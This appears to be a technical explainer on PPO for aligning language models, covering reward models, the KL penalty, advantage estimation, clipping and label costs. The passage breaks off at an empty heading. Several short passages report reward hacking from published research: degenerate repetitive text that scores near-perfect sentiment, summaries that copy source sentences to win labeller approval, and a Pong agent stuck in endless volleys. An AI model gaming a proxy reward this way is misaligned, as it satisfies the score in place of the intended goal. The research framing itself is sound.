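# PPO for aligning language models: strengths, weaknesses, cost and stability

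## How language models are trained on preferences, and where PPO fits

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a system's behaviour, scores the result, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers at OpenAI published it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Two years later, OpenAI researchers used it to train language models on human judgements about which of several texts is best, and in 2022 the company used it for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Training on human judgements in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

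Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps: training a language model that can respond to users, collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model with a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO is one choice of algorithm for the third step, and any problems from the first two steps carry over into it.

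### A language model as a policy

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. To write an answer, software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

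In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in a given situation. A language model is already a policy, where the situation is the prompt and the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the InstructGPT set-up, in which each episode consists of one customer prompt, one answer and one reward. The reward is a single number that comes after as many as a thousand tokens, so it is hard to tell which tokens earned it. To estimate this, PPO uses a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer.

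### From example answers to preference pairs

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the internet, which is a different skill from answering a question. Lambert gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has only been pretrained. The model completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders.

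Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first fix. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model is trained to give those answers higher probability. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists some weaknesses of this objective. The objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the choice of a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones.

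Comparisons avoid some of this, because a person can often recognize a good answer without being able to write it. A preference pair is one prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better one. Absolute scores would carry more information in principle, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up because good labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the changing output.

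### The reward model

A reward model turns the labels into a score for any answer. It is usually a copy of a language model in which a layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, replaces the layer that outputs token probabilities. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, the model sets

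$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

over the dataset. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A gap of 0 predicts an even split and costs a loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 in favour of the chosen answer predicts that labellers will choose it 88% of the time, and the loss falls to 0.13. The same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13.

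The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues set this constant by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations average zero. Because the choice of constant is arbitrary, a reward of 3 means nothing by itself, and reward curves from runs with different reward models are not comparable.

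Researchers train a reward model because PPO samples far more answers than people can label. Ziegler and colleagues sampled two million answers in each of their main PPO runs and had at most 60,000 human labels. The reward model scores the answers that the labellers never saw.

### The objective and its penalty

With a reward model in hand, the obvious aim would be to maximize the expected score. In practice RLHF maximizes the expected score minus a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which the run started:

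$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the policy. Trainers penalize it by subtracting $\beta$ times this log-ratio from the reward. If an answer is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty is about $0.69\beta$.

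Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Ziegler and colleagues demonstrated the second point by training a small model to continue passages from novels, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and no penalty. For every prompt shown, the model produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for varied output, which addresses only the collapse, produced different gibberish with a similar score.

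The penalty keeps the text fluent whether or not the goal is a good one. A bug in the same project once flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model produced fluent text that scored as badly as possible. Because labellers had been told to mark down sexually explicit continuations, the model learned to write only those. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after the run had finished.

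Ziegler and colleagues also write down the policy that would maximize the objective exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

This is the reference model with each answer reweighted by its score, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the reweighting is. At $\beta = 0.02$, the InstructGPT value, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another has its relative probability multiplied by $e^5$, or about 148, so the optimum can lie very far from the reference model. In Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the policy was still well short of the optimum after two million sampled answers, and longer training closed most of the gap. How far a policy drifts therefore depends on how long it is trained as well as on $\beta$.

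PPO uses clipping to limit the incentive to change a token's probability in one round of updates. Clipping is separate from the KL penalty, which measures distance from a fixed model over the whole run and is not specific to PPO.

### Online and offline training

PPO is an online method. Throughout training, it samples new answers from the current policy, scores them and trains on them. Offline methods train on a fixed set of answers, which saves the compute needed for sampling, but the answers stay the same as the policy changes.

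"Online" and "offline" can also describe how a team collects labels, which is how Ziegler and colleagues use the terms. InstructGPT generated its answers online, but its labels were mostly offline, since the reward model stayed fixed during PPO and most of its comparisons came from supervised models. Fixed labels can lead to unintended behavior. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless identical volleys.

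Three other methods will serve as points of comparison for PPO:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) is an offline method that trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model or critic.
- REINFORCE is a simpler and older online method that makes each sampled answer more or less likely according to its reward, usually measured against an average of other rewards, without a critic.
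- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest of the group, which also removes the critic.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

PPO was first developed for robotics and games. It is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. The plain version of such methods makes one update from each batch of data and then discards the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that making several updates from one batch often changed the policy so much that it destroyed performance. Schulman's earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), prevented this with a hard constraint but was complicated to implement. PPO was meant to be as reliable while changing only a few lines of the plain version.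 In tests on 49 Atari games, PPO beat two rivals on 30 games by average reward over the whole of training. By reward at the end of training, the rival ACER won 28 games and PPO won 19. The original case for PPO therefore rested more on fast learning and simplicity than on the best final result.

Training on preferences came from a different line of work and did not use PPO at first. Also in 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained a reward model on their choices. They used TRPO for robots and another policy-gradient method for Atari. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, without anyone writing a reward function for backflips.

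In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO and human preferences to train the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Changing the model's style took very little data. After 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Summarization went less well, because the model learned to copy whole sentences from the Reddit posts it was summarizing. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

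Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit task in 2020 with larger models. They also oversaw labellers much more closely, training them and monitoring their agreement with the researchers. They collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

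InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gave 6 to 36 preference pairs. The table gives the size of each training set, along with the compute used for the 175-billion-parameter model in petaflop/s-days (one is a day of work at $10^{15}$ operations per second).

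| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied | Compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | – | – | 3,640 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Written answers | 4.9 |
| Reward model (6 billion parameters) | 33,207 | Rankings | – |
| PPO | 31,144 | Nothing | 60 |

PPO used about twelve times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning, and the two together used less than 2% as much as pretraining. The figure of 60 includes ordinary next-token training, which the researchers mixed into the PPO run because plain PPO made the model worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. They used eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer. This reversed most of the decline, which raising $\beta$ had failed to do. Compute also stayed low because policies of every size used a reward model and a critic with 6 billion parameters each.

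Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from GPT-3, a model over a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not simply learned the first group's preferences. The training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward model predicted their choices 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.6% for labellers whose data it had not seen. However, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when explicitly asked for it.

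The most useful comparison for judging PPO is with the supervised model, which was trained on the demonstrations but without reinforcement learning. InstructGPT beat it 73.4% of the time. Even this comparison can't separate the effect of PPO from the effect of the ranking data, because no baseline learned from the same rankings by another method.

Four questions therefore remain open about PPO itself. The first is how stable it is, given that Ouyang and colleagues had already found 175-billion-parameter reward models too unstable to be a good starting point for the critic. The second is how much compute it needs, since a critic and a reward model run alongside the policy. The third is how much human data it needs. The fourth is what happens when the feedback is synthetic, with a model or a program supplying the labels or scores instead of the 40 contractors.

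## One PPO update, step by step

PPO training repeats the same round many times. The policy writes answers to a set of prompts, other models compute numbers from those answers, and an optimizer uses the numbers to adjust the policy and the critic in several small steps. The software then discards the answers, and the next round starts with new ones. A single three-token answer is enough to show the arithmetic.

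### Sampling and scoring

The policy samples one or more answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. The software saves the probability the policy gave each token when sampling it, because later steps compare the updated policy's probabilities with these. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, sampled 1,024 rollouts per round in a small test on math problems. They split these into four mini-batches of 256 and took one optimizer step on each.

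The reward model then scores each finished answer. It produces a number at every token, but PPO uses only the one at the end-of-text marker. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) show a summary whose marker gets 0.65, while earlier tokens get values as low as -7.04. They found almost entirely negative values before the marker for every policy and reward model they tried, so PPO relies on the critic, not the reward model's intermediate outputs, for a running estimate of how well an answer is going.

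In the worked example, the three-token answer scores 1.0.

### The penalty, token by token

The log-ratio in the KL penalty is a sum over tokens, because an answer's probability is a product over them, so PPO can charge each token for its own share. Write $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before position $t$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that sampled the answer, and $T$ for the last position. The token rewards are

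$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;\; \text{for } t < T, \qquad r_T = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_T \mid s_T)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_T \mid s_T)}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the three log-ratios are 0.2, -0.1 and 0.3. The rewards are then -0.02 for the first token, 0.01 for the second, and $1.0 - 0.03 = 0.97$ for the third. The second token's reward is positive because the policy gave it a lower probability than the reference model did. This can happen for single tokens even though the KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio over everything the policy might sample, is never negative.

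The rewards add up to 0.96, and nearly all of that comes at the last token. A thousand-token answer follows the same pattern, with many tiny penalties followed by one large reward.

### The critic and the one-step error

$V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction, at position $t$, of the total reward still to come. Developers often start the critic from a copy of the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. The reward model scores finished answers and stays frozen during PPO, but the critic has to keep learning because its predictions for an unfinished answer depend on how the current policy would complete it.

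Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone, 0.6 after the first token and 0.4 after the second. By its forecast, the first token helped and the second did harm. The one-step error (also called the temporal-difference residual) puts a number on this:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which language-model training usually sets to 1, and the value after the last token is 0. The errors are:

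- first token: $-0.02 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.08$
- second token: $0.01 + 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.19$
- third token: $0.97 + 0 - 0.4 = 0.57$

### From errors to advantages

The quantity PPO wants for each token is its advantage, which is the expected reward after choosing that token minus the expected reward before choosing it. A positive advantage means the token was better than the policy's usual choice at that point. Nobody knows the true value, so PPO estimates it, usually with generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

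$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The sum runs to the end of the answer, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. In code, the sum is easiest to compute backwards, since $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the third token gets 0.57, the second gets $-0.19 + 0.95 \times 0.57 \approx 0.352$, and the first gets $0.08 + 0.95 \times 0.352 \approx 0.414$.

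| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.2 | -0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.414 | 0.46 |
| Second | -0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 | -0.19 | 0.352 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction at that point. For the first token this is $0.96 - 0.5 = 0.46$. At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is the one-step error alone, which for the first two tokens does not directly include the final score.

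*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) derives the formula as a weighted average of estimates that cover different numbers of tokens. The first token has three such estimates. The one-token estimate is 0.08, the two-token estimate is $-0.02 + 0.01 + 0.4 - 0.5 = -0.11$, and the estimate that runs to the end is 0.46. With $\lambda = 0.95$, their weights are 0.05, 0.0475 and 0.9025, and the weighted average is again 0.414. The two shorter estimates use a later prediction by the critic in place of the observed final reward, which is called bootstrapping.

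### Bias and variance

Two changes to the example show what $\lambda$ trades away.

First, suppose the answer had scored 0 instead of 1.0, with everything else the same. The first token's advantage falls from 0.46 to -0.54 at $\lambda = 1$, and from 0.414 to -0.489 at $\lambda = 0.95$. At $\lambda = 0$ it stays at 0.08. The same opening token can lead to a good or a bad answer depending on which tokens the policy samples next, and a high $\lambda$ includes that randomness in the first token's advantage, which increases the variance of the estimate.

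Second, suppose the score is again 1.0, but the critic wrongly predicts 0.9 after the first token, where 0.6 would be right. At $\lambda = 0$ the first token's advantage rises from 0.08 to 0.38. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it rises by only 0.015, and at $\lambda = 1$ it doesn't change. If the critic makes the same mistake on every similar answer, it pushes the policy in the same wrong direction every time, and this consistent error is called bias. Using more rollouts averages out variance but not bias, and Schulman, Moritz and colleagues warn that bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

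At $\lambda = 1$ the critic can still be wrong about $V(s_t)$, the prediction that PPO subtracts, but this does not bias the update. The reason is a short calculation that Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of a course on RLHF, goes through. Subtracting any number $b$ that depends only on the text so far changes the expected update by

$$b \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

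where $a$ runs over the possible next tokens. A bad prediction here costs only variance. With $\lambda$ below 1, errors in the critic's later predictions do bias the update. A $\gamma$ below 1 causes bias even if the critic is perfect, because it changes the goal itself.

Lambert gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a typical default for language models. With this value, the observed outcome's weight at the first token shrinks as the answer gets longer. In the three-token example it is 90%, so bootstrapping is light. In a hundred-token answer it is $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.6%, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the critic. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, avoid this by making $\lambda$ depend on the answer's length $H$, with $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha H)$. When $\alpha = 0.5$, the observed outcome keeps about 14% of the weight at the first token of any long answer.

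The critic is meant to let PPO assign credit to individual tokens. Methods without a critic, such as GRPO, usually give every token in an answer the same advantage. But the table suggests that PPO's credit can be imprecise. The critic's forecast implies that the second token was a mistake, yet at $\lambda = 0.95$ PPO still makes it more likely because the answer turned out well. At high $\lambda$, credit for individual tokens emerges mostly from averaging over many answers. A low $\lambda$ can reveal it in a single answer, but only if the critic is accurate.

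### Reusing the answers

With the advantages in hand, a plain policy-gradient method would take one step along

$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

and then need fresh answers. Sampling long answers is slow, so PPO takes several steps on the same rollouts. Lambert puts the usual number at two to four.

After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

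$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximizes the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$. The ratio works because a token that the old policy sampled with probability $\pi_{\text{old}}$, weighted by $\pi / \pi_{\text{old}}$, counts as much on average as if the new policy had sampled it. This corrects the choice of each token given the text before it. It does not correct the text before it, which still comes from the old policy. So the average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ is a good guide to the true reward only while the two policies are close.

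The old policy in this ratio changes every round, unlike the reference model in the KL penalty. If the reference model gives the example's first token a probability of 0.20, a log-ratio of 0.2 means the policy gave it 0.244 when it sampled the answer. If $\rho_1$ reaches 1.3 during the round, the policy now gives it 0.318. At the start of the next round, the ratio returns to 1, but the log-ratio to the reference model has grown from 0.2 to 0.46, so the KL penalty for choosing that token again has more than doubled.

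On the first optimizer step, every ratio should be exactly 1. Huang and colleagues turn off dropout (the random disabling of parts of a network during training) because it changes the ratios. Using separate software for sampling and training can change them too. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the two programs produced different token probabilities even with identical model parameters.

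### Clipping

Nothing in $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ discourages large changes. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective keeps growing as long as the ratio does. PPO therefore maximizes

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. A common choice of $\epsilon$ is 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

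The first token has an advantage of 0.414. If its ratio reaches 1.3, the unclipped term is 0.538 and the clipped term is $1.2 \times 0.414 = 0.497$. The objective uses the minimum, 0.497, which stays the same however much further the ratio rises. The gradient is therefore zero, and this token stops contributing to the update. In the version of the answer that scored 0, the first token's advantage is -0.489. Maximizing the objective now means lowering the token's probability, and the objective becomes flat once the ratio falls below 0.8.

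| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of this token's gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.414 | 1.3 | 0.538 | 0.497 | 0.497 | None |
| 0.414 | 0.7 | 0.290 | 0.331 | 0.290 | Raises its probability |
| -0.489 | 0.7 | -0.342 | -0.391 | -0.391 | None |
| -0.489 | 1.3 | -0.635 | -0.586 | -0.635 | Lowers its probability |

The objective takes the minimum because of the second and fourth rows. Updates for other tokens can push a ratio the wrong way, and a nonzero gradient is then needed to pull it back. With the clipped term alone, the objective would be flat in those rows too. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried that version in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

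Clipping is meant to make the reuse of samples safe, and the original experiments give some evidence that it does. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1:

| Limit on the update | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | -0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
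| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |

The KL penalties in this table are alternatives to clipping, and they measure distance from the policy at the start of the round, not from the reference model. Having some limit clearly mattered, although the unlimited version's average is negative only because it did far worse than random on one task. Clipping beat the penalties by a modest margin. The experiments used tiny networks to control robots, so they don't show which $\epsilon$ is best for a language model.

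### Updating the critic and ending the round

The critic learns from the same rollouts. Its target for each position is the advantage estimate plus its own prediction at the start of the round, and its loss is the squared error:

$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t), \qquad L^{\text{VF}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V(s_t) - \hat{V}_t)^2\big]$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the targets in the example are 0.914, 0.952 and 0.97, while the critic's predictions are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared error is about 0.21, and training raises all three predictions. The targets stay fixed while the critic trains. Because they include the token penalties, the critic learns to predict the score minus the penalties on the tokens still to come.

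Poor critics are a common cause of failed runs. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's targets include its own old predictions. Wei and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets, whatever value they use for the policy, so the critic trains only on the rewards that followed. In the example, those targets would be 0.96, 0.98 and 0.97.

If the policy and critic share one network, the optimizer has to combine both losses, to which Schulman and colleagues add an optional bonus for varied choices. With separate networks, each can have its own loss and learning rate. Qi, Zhou and Lee set the critic's learning rate ten times higher than the policy's in their small test. Separate networks also use more memory, since the policy, critic, reference model and reward model all have to be available during the round.

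The advantages do not change during these steps. After the planned number of passes through the mini-batches, the current policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the software discards the rollouts. The next round measures the ratio against this new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so clipping doesn't restrict drift over a whole run, and only the KL penalty discourages it. For example, a token whose probability rose by 20% in each of ten rounds would end up about six times as likely as at the start.

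### Clipping and the trust region

PPO's limit on the size of each update comes from its predecessor, TRPO. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) proves that a new policy's true performance is at least the estimate from the old policy's samples minus a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. An update that increases this lower bound cannot make the policy worse. The trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old one for the estimate to be reliable.

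Their original bound breaks down at $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, because it divides by $(1-\gamma)^2$. Qi, Zhou and colleagues derive a version for answers of at most $T$ tokens:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - 2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the gain estimated from old samples, and $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance at any point in any answer. This distance measures how much probability has moved, and equals half the sum of the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities. If rewards lie between -1 and 1, answers run to 1,000 tokens and an update moves at most 0.1% of the probability at any point, the term to subtract is about 2. That is the whole range of possible rewards, so the bound gives no practical guarantee for long answers,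 though it does explain why small steps are safer.

TRPO doesn't strictly have the guarantee either. The theoretical penalty makes the steps very small, so Schulman, Levine and colleagues replace it with a hard limit on the KL divergence. They limit the average divergence, estimated from samples, because limiting it at every point is impractical. Policies trained this way tended to improve steadily in their experiments.

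Clipping takes PPO further from the theory. At one point in an answer, the total variation distance between the old and new policies equals half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens that the old policy might sample. Clipping uses $|\rho_t - 1|$ only for the token that was sampled, which Qi, Zhou and colleagues call a noisy single-sample estimate. Clipping also treats rare and common tokens unevenly, which affects stability.

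A sampled token's ratio can also stay near 1 while the rest of the distribution changes greatly. Suppose the old policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new one gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the first token is sampled, its ratio is exactly 1, but the third token has become impossible, so the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, with three or more possible actions, keeping the sampled action's ratio within the limits does not bound the KL divergence.

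In practice, the ratios don't stay within the limits. Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, even though the upper limit was 1.2. Clipping removes a token's own gradient, but all tokens share the same network parameters, so updates for similar tokens can push its ratio further past the limit. Momentum, which keeps the optimizer moving in its recent direction, can do the same. Wang and colleagues checked a million samples and found the conditions for this kind of push in 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that a clipped token also has no gradient to bring its ratio back within the limits.

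*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that bounded ratios bound the total variation distance, even though they leave the KL divergence unbounded. If the ratios stay between 0.5 and 2, then the update stays within a trust region. Clipping makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so someone judging a run should check the measured ratios as well as the value of $\epsilon$.

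### Which part a paper means by "PPO"

The critic is used to compute the advantages, and clipping limits the policy update based on them. The two can be used separately, because $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ works with advantages from any source and GAE works with any method of limiting the update. Recent papers change one part and keep the other, and they differ in which part they call PPO.

| Method | Source of advantages | Limit on the update |
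| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO as published in 2017 | Critic and GAE | Clipped ratio |
| GRPO | Other answers to the same prompt | Clipped ratio |
| "PPO" in Wei and colleagues | Critic and GAE | Mask on extreme ratios |
| Best Practice Critic Optimization | Critic and GAE | Clipped change in probability |
| REINFORCE | Reward minus an average | None |

Qi, Zhou and colleagues define PPO by its clipped objective and therefore count GRPO as a variant of it. Wei and colleagues distinguish PPO from GRPO by its critic. They train both with a mask that drops any token whose ratio falls outside 0.5 to 5, so their comparison tests the source of the advantages, not clipping at 0.2. Best Practice Critic Optimization also keeps the critic, but limits the absolute change in a token's probability. In the small test by Qi, Zhou and Lee, PPO training with ordinary clipping collapsed after an early rise, and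 changing only the clipping rule made it stable at $\lambda = 1$. Both runs used the same critic, so the critic alone can't explain the collapse.

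## What human preference labels cost, and how many PPO needs

PPO needs human labels only to train the reward model. It can then train the policy on any number of unlabelled prompts, as it did for InstructGPT. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so every training example needs a label.

This doesn't mean PPO needs fewer labels. A reward model trained on too few labels gives poor scores, however many prompts it is used on. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave both methods the same labelled pairs, and PPO's only extra data was the answers it sampled. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) varied the number of labelled pairs. DPO did better than online methods such as PPO when labels were scarce, but worse when there were more. A large reward model stood in for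 the human labellers and each setting was run only once, so the experiment can't show how many labels a real project needs before PPO does better than DPO.

### What unlabelled prompts add

Ivison and colleagues also tested how much PPO gains from unlabelled prompts. Their 13-billion-parameter starting model solved 46% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They then ran PPO on GSM8K's training questions, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model scoring the answers, and the share solved rose to 62%.

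The gain depended on the reward model. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on the UltraFeedback dataset gave worse maths results with prompts from other sources than with UltraFeedback's own. Extra prompts did not improve a general assistant either. Mixing in maths and coding prompts lowered the average over 11 benchmarks from 62.8 to 62.4, and from 65.8 to 58.9 when the researchers repeated the experiment with a Llama 3 model. Unlabelled prompts are cheap, but they help only where the reward model can score the answers accurately, which depends partly on the labels it was trained on.

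### Prices in 2026

Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt. A label from a frontier AI model costs less than $0.01. A model labelled the 60,908 pairs in UltraFeedback. Human labels for those pairs would cost about $61,000 at $1 each and $609,000 at $10 each, while model labels would cost less than $610.

A labeller who ranks nine answers to one prompt, as some did for InstructGPT, produces 36 pairs, so a price of $10 per prompt works out at about 28 cents per pair. But the pairs share nine answers and one person's judgement, so the reward model learns less from them than it would from 36 separate comparisons.

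Expert labels can cost far more than $10. In October 2026, recruiters advertised $400 an hour for lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to compare two answers about a contract, the label costs $100 in pay alone, and the firm that supplies the lawyer adds its own share. Mercor, one of the largest such firms, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. With the same split, the customer would pay $150 per label, or $750,000 for 5,000 labels.

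Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% came from companies that build foundation models. The Information reported these figures, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

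Neither figure separates preference labels from other data. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes demand shifting from labels to tasks, simulated environments and programs that check answers. It reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, which is a different product from a preference label.

### How many labels a run needs

The number of comparisons used in published runs varies by a factor of more than 200. Ziegler and colleagues changed GPT-2's writing style with 5,000 comparisons, which would now cost $5,000 to $50,000 at $1 to $10 each. Stiennon and colleagues used 64,832 for summaries, or about $65,000 to $648,000. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million comparisons for its chat models. An online summary of the paper gives the total as 1.42 million, which would cost $1.4 million to $14 million.

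More labels don't reliably give a better model. Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on each of 14 datasets. Training on HelpSteer's 9,270 human-labelled examples raised the benchmark average from 56.8 to 58.0, while training on HH-RLHF's 158,530 raised it to 58.1. HelpSteer's labellers scored qualities such as helpfulness separately, which may have made each label more informative.

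Similarly, with PPO, replacing UltraFeedback with a mix of six datasets raised a 13-billion-parameter reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better answer, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the average score of the policy trained with that reward model fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. A team with a fixed budget should therefore buy a small set of labels and train a policy with it before assuming that buying more will help.

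### Disagreement between labellers

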